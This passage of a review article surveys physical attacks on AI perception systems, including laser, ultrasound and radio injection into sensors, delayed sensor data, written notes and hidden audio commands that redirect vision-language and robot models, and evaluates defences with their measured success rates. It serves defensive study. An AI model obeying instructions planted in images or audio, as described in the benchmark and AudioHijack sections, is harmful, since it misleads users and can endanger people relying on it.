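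Simulated blinding is also gentler than saturation, because even the strong setting keeps 10% of the scene. Suppose a wall has a value of 60, a person in front of it has 120, and the laser pattern has 200 at that point. The blended values are

$$0.1 \times 60 + 0.9 \times 200 = 186 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 120 + 0.9 \times 200 = 192.$$

A network can still use a difference of 6. In a saturated camera both values would be 255.

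The paper also doesn't say how the team converted the software settings into real signals for the physical tests, or whether the arm's cameras had a stabiliser, which the blur attack requires. A tester who repeats this work should record the real camera images during the attack and play them back to the simulated robot. If the simulated robot then fails too, the artificial signal was too mild. If it still succeeds, the results differ because of the task, the tuning or the arm.

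### What ten trials can show

Ten trials are enough to detect a total collapse but not a moderate effect. After zero completions in ten, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true completion rate $p$ is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.025,$$

which gives $p \approx 31\%$. An arm that completes none of ten attempts could therefore still complete almost a third of them in the long run.

π0's fall from 10 of 10 to 6 of 10 under purple stripes is an unclear case. Fisher's exact test asks how likely such an uneven split would be if the interference had no effect. There were four failures in 20 trials, and all four fell in the same group of ten. The chance of this is

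$$p = 2 \times \binom{10}{4} \Big/ \binom{20}{4} = \frac{420}{4845} \approx 0.09.$$

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the stripes may still be harmful, because ten trials per condition are too few to tell. With 20 trials per condition and the same proportions, $p$ would be about 0.003.

A poor baseline makes weak effects even harder to detect. OpenVLA completed only 5 of 10 trials with no attack, so its 3 of 10 after a false command is almost no evidence of an effect ($p \approx 0.65$). The study also included 32 comparisons on the arm, eight attacks on each of four models. Even if no attack had an effect, one or two comparisons could fall below a threshold of 0.05 by chance.

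The number of trials should depend on the claim the tester wants to make. To claim that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 72 trials with no successes, using the same 95% interval. The tester should also mix attacked and clean trials in random order, because a gripper that slips more as the day goes on would otherwise look like the effect of an attack.

### When several sensors help

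Several sensors help when different things make them fail. If an attacker can fool each of two sensors 10% of the time, independently, both fail together only 1% of the time. But suppose one signal can also disturb both at once, with probability $c$. The chance that both fail is then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = c + (1-c)\,p^2.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.05$, the risk rises from 1% to about 6%. Most of it comes from the shared cause, such as interference through a common power cable, so a third sensor on the same cable would barely reduce it.

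The way the software combines the data matters as much as the number of sensors. *Early fusion* merges raw data or simple features before the model detects objects. It can combine faint evidence from two sensors, but it depends on the data being aligned in space and time. *Late fusion* detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then matches the results, for instance by checking whether two bounding boxes overlap enough. As with alarm detectors that combine infrared and radar, requiring both sensors to agree makes it easier to hide an object, while accepting a detection from either makes it easier to create a false one.

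Researchers have recommended sensor fusion as a defence much more often than they have tested it. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars. Only 7 examined attacks on systems that combine sensors, and in several of those the attack disturbed just one sensor. Sixteen studies proposed a defence that uses several sensors but gave no evidence that it would stop the attack they studied. Only 15 included real-world tests.

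Khan and colleagues also tried to show that matching false signals could defeat fusion. In a recorded street scene, they inserted a picture of a pedestrian and a cluster of laser scanner points at the same place. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. This is weak evidence, because they show only one scene and simulated both signals. They also name the detector as PointPillars, which they describe in their background section as using only laser data, so the camera may have contributed nothing to the result.

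### DejaVu: genuine data at the wrong time

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu, in which the attacker delays genuine data from one sensor and labels it as current. The car then combines, for example, the current camera image with a laser scan from a moment earlier.

The researchers tested two models that detect objects and one that tracks them. The table gives their scores for cars, out of 100, when the data arrived one frame late. The detection score is average precision, and the tracking score also falls when the software confuses one car with another.

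| Model | No delay | Camera late | Laser scanner late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detection | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, detection | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking | 82.1 | 72.4 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

MVXNet uses a camera and a laser sensor but locates cars almost entirely from the laser data, so the camera offers little protection when that data is faulty. The tracker depends mainly on the camera, and a delay of three frames cut its score to 22.1. An attacker who knows which sensor a system relies on can target that sensor alone.

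These scores can both overstate and understate the danger. Average precision counts a slightly misplaced box as a miss, so a fall from 84.1 to 9.7 does not mean that most cars went undetected. The tracking score, however, stayed at 80.9 when both sensors lagged by the same five frames. It evidently depends on whether tracks are consistent, not on how old they are. At ten frames a second, the data would be half a second old, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

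BEVFusion's results also warrant caution because its score was 30.5 whether the laser data was one frame late or five, even though older data should match the camera image less well.

In one driving-simulator run, replayed laser data made the car fail to detect an oncoming truck and collide with it. In another, it made the car brake for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues give no success rate for these runs and did not test a physical car. The attacker also needs access to the car's internal network, which someone with a laser at the roadside does not have. But accidental delays can cause the same fault, so a tester should delay each sensor in turn, then all of them together, even if the network seems secure.

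### Two benchmarks and what their scores mean

The experiments in *Phantom Menace* required a specially equipped laboratory. Benchmarks are easier to repeat because they use altered files. Two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover robots and driving, but neither sends a signal to a real sensor. The benchmark in *RedPhys* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026), previously called REALM, tests answers to questions about a scene. *VLA-Risk*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, mostly tests robot actions.

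| | RedPhys | VLA-Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 832 test cases | 3,784 episodes in 296 scenarios |
| Models | 13 vision-language models | OpenVLA, π0 and a driving model, OpenEMMA |
| Attacks | 12, using altered pictures, pictures of text or added prompts | Words laid over the picture, or impossible instructions |
| Outcome | Wrong answers | Failed tasks, attempts at impossible tasks, errors in a predicted route |

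RedPhys counts any wrong answer as a successful attack, but the models were wrong 32.9% of the time without an attack, so the scores are meaningful only after subtracting this baseline. An instruction added to the user's prompt produced wrong answers in 64.8% of cases, 32 points above the baseline. The best attack that altered the picture reached 54.6%, a gain of 22 points, and simply blending in another picture gained 12 points. PhysPatch, the only picture attack confined to physically plausible regions, had no measurable effect at 33.0%, despite its earlier success with false stop signs.

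The strongest attack in RedPhys requires control of the user's text, which a person in front of a camera doesn't have. Lou and colleagues also switched off the models' explicit reasoning, so a product that reasons before it answers may score differently.

Tests of agents with tools add to the evidence on fusion. Under visual attacks, an agent that could zoom and rotate the picture scored between 5.0 points lower and 5.7 points higher than the model alone, depending on the model. Zooming helps the agent check details, but the agent is still examining the same altered picture, without data from a second sensor.

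VLA-Risk reports that impossible instructions succeed in 64% of cases and misleading words in the picture in 39%, and concludes that instructions are the more damaging route. The two figures measure different things. With $S_0$ for the normal completion rate and $S_a$ for the rate under attack, the benchmark calculates

$$A_{\text{picture}} = \frac{S_0 - S_a}{S_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{S_a}{S_0}.$$

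In the spatial tasks, OpenVLA's completion rate fell from 82% to 39% with misleading words and from 82% to 71% with impossible instructions. The benchmark reports these as attack success rates of 52% and 87%. A robot that stopped working altogether would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Both measures are useful, since a robot should not attempt an impossible task, but comparing them does not show which attack does more harm.

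Some of the scores need checking as well. Two of OpenVLA's instruction scores are given as 68% and 60%, but the benchmark's own formula gives 56% and 32%. The driving success rates are all multiples of one ninth, so they may be based on very few cases, although the benchmark lists 20 driving scenarios for each attack. One of the benchmark's more useful findings is that misleading words in view made OpenVLA take about 21 more steps on average in tasks it still completed. Completion rates don't measure this delay.

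### How old the tested models are

The robot models in Phantom Menace date from June 2024 to February 2025, so they are 22 to 30 months old in December 2026. VLA-Risk used two of the same models. Earlier attacks on such models were also tested on only a few of them. Of the eight for which *RedVLA* (2026) gives a count, five were tested on one model, one on two models and two on three.

Robot models have since advanced. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) cites π0.5 from April 2025, π\*0.6 from November 2025 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. Neither Phantom Menace nor VLA-Risk tested any of these. RedPhys is more recent and tested models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-Flash, but only on their answers to questions, without letting them move anything.

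More training data may help newer robots cope with damaged images. It may not help against false speech, because a robot that follows instructions more reliably could also follow a stranger's instructions more reliably, as OpenVLA-OFT did. A buyer should therefore ask for test results from the exact model and software version on the robot, and ask for the tests to be repeated after each update that changes the model, the cameras or how the software combines their data.

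## Protecting the sensor and its signal

A company can update a robot's model overnight, but it has to build in most of the sensors' protection before it sells the robot. Xiao and colleagues trace out-of-band weaknesses to four stages of production: choosing the transducer, designing the circuit, packaging and assembly, and final testing. An owner can do little more than add a cover or install software that checks what the sensor recorded.

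There is little evidence on which defences work. When Giechaskiel and Rasmussen reviewed the proposed defences in 2020, few researchers had tested theirs in practice. No hardware protection stops a printed patch or a written note, because a good camera should record both accurately.

### Covers and optical filters

Ultrasound turns into speech inside the microphone, so a cover has to stop it before it gets there. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, describe a 3D-printed resin cover that needs no power and no change to the device. It contains small cavities that absorb sound much as a bottle resonates at one note. A cavity of depth $h$ and neck radius $r$ absorbs best at

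$$f_0 = \frac{c}{4(h+r)},$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound. If $h+r$ is 3.4 millimetres, $f_0$ is about 25 kHz. Each cavity covers only 1 to 2 kHz, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. Cavities placed a tenth of a millimetre apart influence each other and absorb a wider band, which reduced the number to three. In simulation, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. The cover also has a coiled channel that distorts sound between 2 and 4 kHz, where audible adversarial examples often hide their changes, and an opaque wall against lasers.

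In tests on five phones and four smart speakers, with 30 attempts per attack, the cover blocked every ultrasonic attack at long range and more than 93% at half a metre. It also blocked more than 97% of audible adversarial attacks from 10 centimetres. If 7% of attempts get through, an attacker who can try ten times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, so the cover doesn't replace a PIN for unlocking the front door by voice.

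Some of the evidence is weaker than these rates suggest. Ning and colleagues compare their results with success rates from earlier papers, so a buyer should ask for results from the same attack on the same device with the cover off. For lasers, they found that no light reached a sensor behind the cover, but they didn't aim a laser command at a covered device. The devices understood all genuine commands, but these were all short, such as "Play music". Dictation would be a harder test, because the cover distorts frequencies that carry consonants.

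The cover may also interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. The version for smart speakers protects one microphone, so a speaker with six needs six covers. It doesn't block radio interference, and the team didn't test it against ultrasound that arrives through a table.

Cameras are harder to protect because visible laser light enters through the same lens as light from the scene. An infrared filter costs little, but it protects many security cameras only by day. A filter that blocks one laser colour lets the others through and tints the picture.

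### Jamming ultrasound with ultrasound

The defence in *SUAD* needs no cover. The phone's own loudspeaker continuously plays a quiet, computed disturbance on an 18 kHz carrier, which spoils an ultrasonic command inside the microphone. Suppose the attacker's signal is $(1+v)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$, where $v$ is the hidden voice, and the phone's signal is $\delta\cos(2\pi f_x t)$. The low-frequency part of the squared sum is

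$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+v)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 + (1+v)\,\delta\cos\big(2\pi(f_c-f_x)t\big).$$

The last term mixes the disturbance into the command. With no attacker, only $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ remains, which is tiny because $\delta$ is small.

Liu and colleagues report that, in experiments on six phones, this defence blocked over 98% of attempts to wake the assistant with three kinds of ultrasonic attack from 50 centimetres away. The assistants still responded normally to 100 genuine wake-up commands. The 98% includes attempts that would have failed anyway, but the researchers' own attack had woken the assistants about 90% of the time without the defence, so the defence caused most of the failures.

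The equation suggests a limit that a tester should check. An attack at 22 kHz puts the disturbance at 4 kHz, in the middle of the speech range, but an attack at 40 kHz puts it at 22 kHz, where the microphone's filter removes it. Real microphones don't follow the equation exactly, and the team reports over 98% at all the frequencies it tried, but a buyer should ask which frequencies those were.

Constant ultrasound also has drawbacks. Many children can hear it at 18 kHz. In *EarArray*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues rejected an earlier defence that emitted ultrasound because of reported headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and because it can drive away pets. This kind of jamming also doesn't work against lasers or radio interference, which have no ultrasonic carrier for it to mix with.

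### Shielding and circuit layout

Radio interference enters a sensor through wires and circuit-board tracks that act as antennas. A track picks up radio waves best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long, so a 5-centimetre track responds most strongly near 1.5 GHz and a 1-centimetre track near 7.5 GHz. Shorter tracks pick up less at lower frequencies, and the interference they pick up is further in frequency from the real signal, which makes it easier to filter out.

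A designer can also send the signal $v$ down one wire and its opposite down another. The receiver subtracts the two, which doubles the signal and cancels any noise $n$ that reached both wires equally:

$$(v+n)-(-v+n)=2v.$$

Differential inputs read the difference between two wires, which cancels interference that reaches both equally. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, Foo Kune and colleagues used such inputs to weaken injected signals by up to 30 decibels, so an attacker would need up to 1,000 times the power for the same effect. The cancellation is weaker when the wires are poorly matched. Camera data links commonly use such pairs of wires, and Jiang and colleagues still produced purple stripes in images sent over them.

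In another of Foo Kune's tests, a metal shield weakened the attacker's signal by 40 decibels, even with large gaps in it. In open space, an attacker with the same equipment would have to come 100 times closer to make up for that, such as from 1 metre to 1 centimetre. A shield adds weight and cost, and every opening for a lens, microphone or cable weakens it. Replacing the cable with optical fibre removes the wire that acts as an antenna, but requires redesigning the product.

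Soft materials can shield against sound in a similar way, though they also trap heat. In one experiment on hard drives, foam greatly reduced the effect of sound but did little at low frequencies, and the drive ran 10 °C hotter. An inertial sensor in a sealed case might have the same problem.

### Filtering before conversion

A filter has to come before the part that creates the false signal. A simple low-pass filter lets through the fraction

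$$\lvert H(f)\rvert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_{\text{cut}})^2}}$$

of a signal's strength. With $f_{\text{cut}}$ at 20 kHz, it passes 55% of a 30 kHz ultrasonic carrier but, in theory, only 0.002% of a 1 GHz radio wave. Filtering is therefore much easier against radio than against ultrasound, which needs a steeper and more expensive filter. A real filter does worse against radio, because even a short piece of wire behind it can pick up the wave again.

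Foo Kune's team added a low-pass filter to a Bluetooth headset, which weakened the injected signal by 40 decibels but let ordinary audio through. In other circuits, filtering the signal before it reached the nonlinear part reduced false steady voltages by a factor of up to 12.5. The extra components can be bulky and add some noise.

A filter is nearly useless if it comes too late in the signal path. Khazaaleh and colleagues attacked gyroscopes with ultrasound and found that a filter set to 10 Hz did not remove the false readings, even though the sensor resonated at thousands of hertz. The signal had evidently shifted to a low frequency before it reached the filter.

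### Randomised sampling and exposure

Aliasing produces a convincing false movement only if the converter samples at regular intervals. If each sample comes slightly early or late at random, it measures the vibration at a random point in its cycle, and the errors tend to cancel. For a 5,000 Hz vibration, the timing has to vary by at least one full cycle, or 0.2 milliseconds. That is only 0.2% of the cycle of a real 10 Hz movement, so it barely distorts the true reading.

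The cost comes from the averaging. After $N$ random samples, a vibration of amplitude $A$ typically leaves an error of

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{2N}}.$$

Averaging fifty samples reduces the error to a tenth of $A$, but at 200 samples a second this takes a quarter of a second and blurs any faster movement. Another method adds two samples taken half a vibration cycle apart to cancel the vibration immediately, but it works only near a resonant frequency that the designer knows.

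Neither method removes the false steady reading that a clipping amplifier produces. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen consider better sampling insufficient on its own because it changes what an attacker can inject without preventing injection.

Randomising a camera's exposure would probably help less. It could stop an attacker from placing a coloured band at a chosen height, but in experiments by Köhler and colleagues, the bands fell on random rows and still hid many objects. A chip that exposes all its rows at once avoids the bands.

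### EarArray: comparing the microphones

Software can also check the recorded signal. EarArray, from 2021, looks for hidden ultrasonic commands by comparing how loud the same speech is at several microphones. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, and it bends less easily around objects. Across a smart speaker 10 centimetres wide, the difference in bending matters more. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of 69 centimetres and bends around the device, while a 25 kHz sound has a wavelength of 1.4 centimetres and leaves a quieter area behind it.

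Microphones at the back of the device receive less ultrasound than those at the front. Each microphone turns the ultrasound into speech by squaring the signal, which widens the gap. EarArray measures how much the sound level varies between microphones and how closely their frequency content matches. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to decide whether a voice command was genuine.

The team built a cylinder with five microphones and a phone-shaped block with three, then played ordinary and ultrasonic versions of five commands.

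| Test | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Cylinder, overall | 99% |
| Cylinder, attacker behind an obstacle | 97.7–100% |
| Cylinder near two walls | 97.8–100% |
| Phone-shaped block | Above 96.8% |
| Cylinder between two ultrasonic sources at equal distances | 91.1% |

When an attack uses two sources, each sends sound into the other's acoustic shadow, and in that test EarArray caught only 85.7% of the attacks. EarArray also identified which quarter of the room an attack came from, with 97.89% accuracy in the worst quarter and no errors in the other three.

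These results depend on having at least three microphones that face different ways and software that can read each one separately. Many phones have suitable microphones, but phone makers did not let outside apps record from them individually, so the team built its own prototypes. The smart speakers it examined had all their microphones on the top surface, where the shadow is weaker. The microphones must also be well matched, because one with a weaker response reduced the cylinder's accuracy.

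Accuracy on genuine speech matters most in daily use. For the command it handled worst, EarArray made the wrong decision about 1.6% of the time. If it rejected genuine speech at that rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have one refused about every three days. The team expects EarArray to detect lasers too, because a beam normally hits only one microphone, but it did not test this.

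Comparing microphones still has an advantage over older detectors, which look for traces of distortion in a single recording. Ning and colleagues recorded one command repeatedly on several devices, and one such trace varied by 81% between devices. The older detector then accepted an attack as genuine on three phones. A manufacturer that uses this kind of detector needs to calibrate it for each device model.

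### Asking the user to repeat the request

If an assistant switches itself off whenever it detects an attack, anyone who can trigger the detector can silence the assistant. The infrasound detector in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* instead prompts the user to repeat the request. It measures how the recording's energy is spread across frequencies and prompts for a repeat if the spread is closer to that of typical disturbed recordings than clean ones. The model then receives both recordings and an instruction to rely only on what they have in common.

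Repeating the audio without interference raised the mean accuracy of six models from 28.5% to 46.1%. The 28.5% matches their average on the emotion test and the speech questions combined, where they scored 53.6% on clean audio, so the repeat recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy (17.6 of 25.1 percentage points). The gain was smaller when the interference continued during the repeat.

If the second recording is clean, the model could use it alone and should score close to 53.6%. A better design might run the detector on the second recording too, and discard the first if the second passes. This would also avoid some of the accuracy loss from combining two recordings. When Zhang and colleagues forced the system to ask for a repeat of clean audio, most scores barely changed, but Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on general questions fell from 75% to 62%.

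The false alarm rate depends on the kind of speech. On emotional speech, the detector caught every disturbed recording, but only 81% of its alarms were correct. If the test had equal numbers of clean and disturbed clips, the detector wrongly flagged about 23% of the clean ones. Most users will never encounter an infrasound attack, so nearly all the requests to repeat that they receive would be false alarms.

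Filtering out everything below 20 Hz recovered less accuracy than asking for a repeat, although it sounds simpler. One possible reason is that saturation destroys part of the speech before the filter can act. If so, the filter would have to come before the converter.

### Challenge and response

An active sensor can test whether an echo comes from its own signal. Shoukry and colleagues' PyCRA, which Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe, briefly switches off the sensor's emission at times an attacker can't predict. Anything the sensor receives during these pauses must come from another source. A sensor can also randomly vary the direction or shape of its pulses and reject echoes that don't change with them.

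The method relies on the attacker needing time to notice the silence and stop. If that takes 10 microseconds, the sensor has to take at least 100,000 samples a second to be sure of catching the attacker's signal during the silence. Critics have argued that this is too demanding for many devices. The method also doesn't expose an intruder who carries rotating reflectors past a radar, because those echoes are reflections of the radar's own signal.

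Cameras and microphones send nothing out, so they have no emission to vary. A camera can't switch off the sun to see whether the light in the picture disappears. Zhang and Rasmussen found a partial substitute, which is to switch the sensor itself on and off in a secret pattern. The wire should carry no signal while the sensor is off, so any voltage then must have entered further along. An attacker who guesses a pattern of $n$ random bits succeeds with probability

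$$P = 2^{-n},$$

or about one in 1,000 for ten bits.

Each bit of the pattern needs two samples, one with the sensor on and one with it off. A microphone that delivers 16,000 measurements a second would need 320,000 samples a second if each measurement used a ten-bit pattern. The method also detects only interference that enters after the switch. A laser that moves the microphone's diaphragm produces no signal while the microphone is off, just like a real voice, so the method does not detect it.

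### What a signature proves

A digital signature proves which device a recording came from, but the device also signs any false signal its sensor picks up. The table shows which kinds of tampering a signature reveals.

| What happened | Is the signature still valid? |
|---|---|
| Someone edited a frame on the network | No |
| Someone sent yesterday's recording again | Yes, so the receiver must also check a signed time or counter |
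| Interference corrupted the cable between the image chip and the processor | No if the chip signs, yes if the processor signs |
| A laser put a command into the microphone | Yes |
| The camera filmed a fake scene on a monitor | Yes |
| Someone forged a recording with a stolen key | Yes |

The first three rows are good reasons to sign data as close to the sensor as possible. A signed raw frame is also better evidence after an accident than signed video that the processor has cleaned up, because the raw frame may still contain traces of a laser or radio interference. But a valid signature on a voice recording only confirms which microphone picked up the command, so it isn't enough reason for a robot to unlock a door.

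## Protecting the model and the actions it can take

Some false signals will get past the sensor's protection and reach the model as ordinary data. A developer can train the model to cope with them, or add software that checks for signs of an attack. Both approaches sometimes fail, so the system also needs limits on what a misled model can do.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs together with the correct answers. In its classic form, each step searches for the most damaging change within a budget, then adjusts the model to reduce the error:

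$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $\ell$ measures its error. The inner search takes a lot of computation. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu and colleagues used a version that needs less. They first trained four robot models on clean demonstrations, then continued with a mixture in which 30% of the data contained a simulated camera attack. They chose each attack at random from six kinds and a range of strengths. The models therefore learned to handle typical attacks rather than the worst one an attacker could find.

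OpenVLA gained the most. The table shows the average share of simulated tasks it completed across the four task sets under medium-strength attacks.

| Attack | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 74% |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0% | 44% |
| Coloured laser bands | 24% | 68% |
| Purple stripes from interference | 43% | 62% |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% |
| Lost rows from interference | 4% | 16% |
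| Projected image | 42% | 45% |

Individual results differ widely from the averages. On the Object tasks, success under blur rose from 0% to 66.6%, but under lost rows it rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%, probably because the simulated loss removes a fifth of the picture and shifts everything below it, so a model with one camera can no longer locate objects. OpenVLA-OFT, which has several cameras, rose from 75% to 93% under the same attack.

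Lu and colleagues report a performance loss of about 3% on clean data. That matches OpenVLA's average loss, while the average across all four models was only 1.4 percentage points. But π0 lost almost 8 points on the Long tasks, so a buyer should ask about the loss on the tasks that matter to them.

The team describes the trained models as robust to unfamiliar disturbances, but it tested them on the same six simulated attacks it had used in training. It didn't run them on the real arm, where the models without this training had done far worse than in simulation. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, and Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, warn that adversarial training often fails against unseen types of attack. A fairer test would leave one kind of attack out of training and then measure the models' success against it.

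PDA needs no training. It rewords the user's question, splits it into simpler ones and combines the answers, which makes vision-language models more robust to altered images. It would probably help less against a readable sign, because the same sign is in the image for every version of the question.

### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the result. The best-known method against patches is double masking, which *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) developed for image classifiers.

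The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the software covers one part of the picture at a time and classifies each version. The masks overlap enough that at least one of them hides the whole patch. On a clean picture, all versions usually get the same label, and the software returns it. If the labels differ, the software takes each version with a minority label and tries every possible second mask on it. If the first mask had already hidden the patch, the label stays the same under every second mask, and the software returns it. If it hadn't, one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the label, so the software discards the minority label. If the software discards every minority label, it returns the majority label.

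This reasoning assumes that the classifier still recognises the object with any two masks over the picture. Where that holds for a test image, no patch up to the stated size can make the defended classifier wrong, whatever its pattern or position and however much the attacker knows. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, it held for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. The other images have no guarantee, though they aren't necessarily vulnerable. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%. Because the check requires the correct label, it can be run on a labelled test set but not on a picture that a car has just taken.

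The size of the patch drives the cost. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), a mask must be at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide, where $p$ is the width of the largest patch and $s$ is the step from one mask to the next. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 2% patch is about 32 pixels wide. With steps of 33 pixels, each mask is 64 pixels wide and 36 masks cover the picture. Steps of 17 pixels allow masks of 48 pixels, which hide less of the scene, but the software then needs 144 of them and over 10,000 pairs.

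A fixed limit in pixels is a problem for anything that moves, because a patch fills more of the image as the camera approaches. If the same camera has a 60-degree view, a poster 30 centimetres wide reaches 32 pixels at about 1.8 metres, and the guarantee no longer holds if a robot comes any closer. The guarantee doesn't cover lasers, blur or lost rows, which can affect the whole frame. It does cover a small written note, because the proof doesn't depend on what the patch contains.

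*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to pictures with several labels. *CertMask* (2025) needs fewer checks than the original method, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

### Certificates for actions and open-ended answers

Two masked pictures rarely lead a robot model to exactly the same movement. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, therefore ask only that the movements be close. The software computes a movement $A_i$ with mask $i$ over the picture, then a movement $A_{i,j}$ with each second mask $j$ added. It certifies $A_i$ if, for every $j$,

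$$d(A_{i,j},\,A_i) \le \tau\,Q_{i,j}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two movements, $Q_{i,j}$ is how much that pair of masks normally changes the movement, and $\tau$ is a tolerance set from clean runs. The full formula adds a tiny constant to $Q_{i,j}$. One of the second masks must hide the patch, so the accepted movement is close to one that the patch couldn't influence.

This certifies only that the robot's movements are consistent, so a robot that consistently misses the cup whenever part of the picture is hidden can still be certified. The team set the tolerance so that up to half of clean runs could go uncertified. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but would also accept movements further from the clean ones.

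In simulation, the defended OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks despite a patch, all with a certificate. The defended π0 completed 83.5% of tasks overall, but only 61.75% with a certificate. On a real robot arm running π0.5, a patch cut the success rate from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, and half of those successes had a certificate. With only ten trials per condition, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

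The method is also slow. With 64 masks, one of the settings *CertVLA* tests, it must run the model at least 66 times for each certified decision, and over 4,000 times in the worst case.

Open-ended answers need a different approach, since two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add random noise to a picture many times, collect the model's answers and let a second language model group those with the same meaning. The largest group wins. If the noise has strength $\sigma$ and the winning group has a probability of at least $p$, no change to the picture smaller than

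$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the value they used, and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one colour of one pixel from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1. The guarantee therefore covers faint noise across the picture but not even a one-pixel patch of full contrast.

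The proof holds if the grouping model is wrong less than half the time. In the experiments the groups were "harmful" and "harmless", so the certificate covered only whether an answer was harmful, not what it said. Processing a hundred noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre processors and gave about half the radius of 10,000 copies. That may be fast enough for answering a question about a photograph, but not for steering a robot.

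*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead certifies the image encoder by limiting how far a small change to the image can turn the encoder's output vector. It leaves certifying the generated text to later work. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying the whole path from picture to answer as an unsolved challenge. A supplier who offers a "certified" vision-language model should therefore say which part is certified and against what size of change.

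### Filtering written instructions

*Devil in the Lens* presents a filter that checks notes and signs in a picture before the model sees it. Text recognition software finds the writing, and a small language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction. The filter blurs any text that scores above 0.7 and leaves the rest readable.

The filter reduced the share of photographs in which a note made the model call a hazard safe from 100% to 15% for Qwen3-VL-235B, from 88% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 62% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4. These are large improvements, but the remaining errors could still injure a blind wearer. The researchers say the filter interferes with ordinary use only to a limited extent, but they don't report how often it blurs harmless signs, so a buyer can't tell whether it would also hide a "wet floor" sign.

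They also tried a second defence inside the image encoder. It compares the embeddings of the original and blurred pictures and moves the parts that differ most back towards the blurred version. On wrong directions, the only task they report, it cut the attack's success rate from 35% to 8% for Llama 3.2 11B, exactly the same result as the filter alone. Since the second defence uses the filter's output as its reference for a clean picture, it can't be expected to catch a note that the filter missed.

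### Separating overlapping voices

In the July 2026 study of commands played over a user's speech, Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no prior recording of the user's voice. Software splits the sound into two tracks and ignores the second if it is very quiet. Otherwise, it transcribes the second track and blocks the request if that track contains meaningful words in a different voice from the first.

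The average attack success rate across ten kinds of attack and 11 agents fell from 49% to 14%. The rate for noise-like commands fell from 49% to 6%, but foreign-language commands still worked 29% of the time and ultrasonic ones 34%. The team says its detector does especially well against ultrasound, which is hard to reconcile with ultrasonic commands having the highest remaining success rate in its table.

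False alarms depend almost entirely on whether other people are talking. With recorded background noise from a station, a street, a bus and a park, the software wrongly blocked at most 3 of 200 genuine requests. It blocked 28 (14%) in a cafeteria and 70 (35%) in a meeting room. The software can't tell a colleague's remark from an attacker's command, because both are meaningful speech in another voice.

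Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask the user to confirm in such cases, and accept that this makes it less convenient. If the confirmation is spoken, the attacker may be able to say "yes" too. Liu and colleagues also expect the defence to be less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's voice, and leave both attacks to future work.

### Warnings, self-review and attention

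Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack, their attack, which hides instructions in a recording's echo. The least demanding defence was a prompt that warned the model about injected instructions and gave examples. It lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attacker's aims.

They then asked the model to review its own answer against the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. It almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it couldn't hear, since an honest assistant sometimes gives the same replies.

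Another test hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. When the test was set to miss attacks and flag clean recordings at the same rate, that rate was between 21% and 36%. Compressing or filtering the recording beforehand was even less effective.

The most successful detector looked for the shift in attention that makes AudioHijack work. It was a simple classifier trained on the difference between how much attention the audio and the user's request received throughout the network. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. It requires access to the model's internals, so most companies that rent a model from a supplier can't use it.

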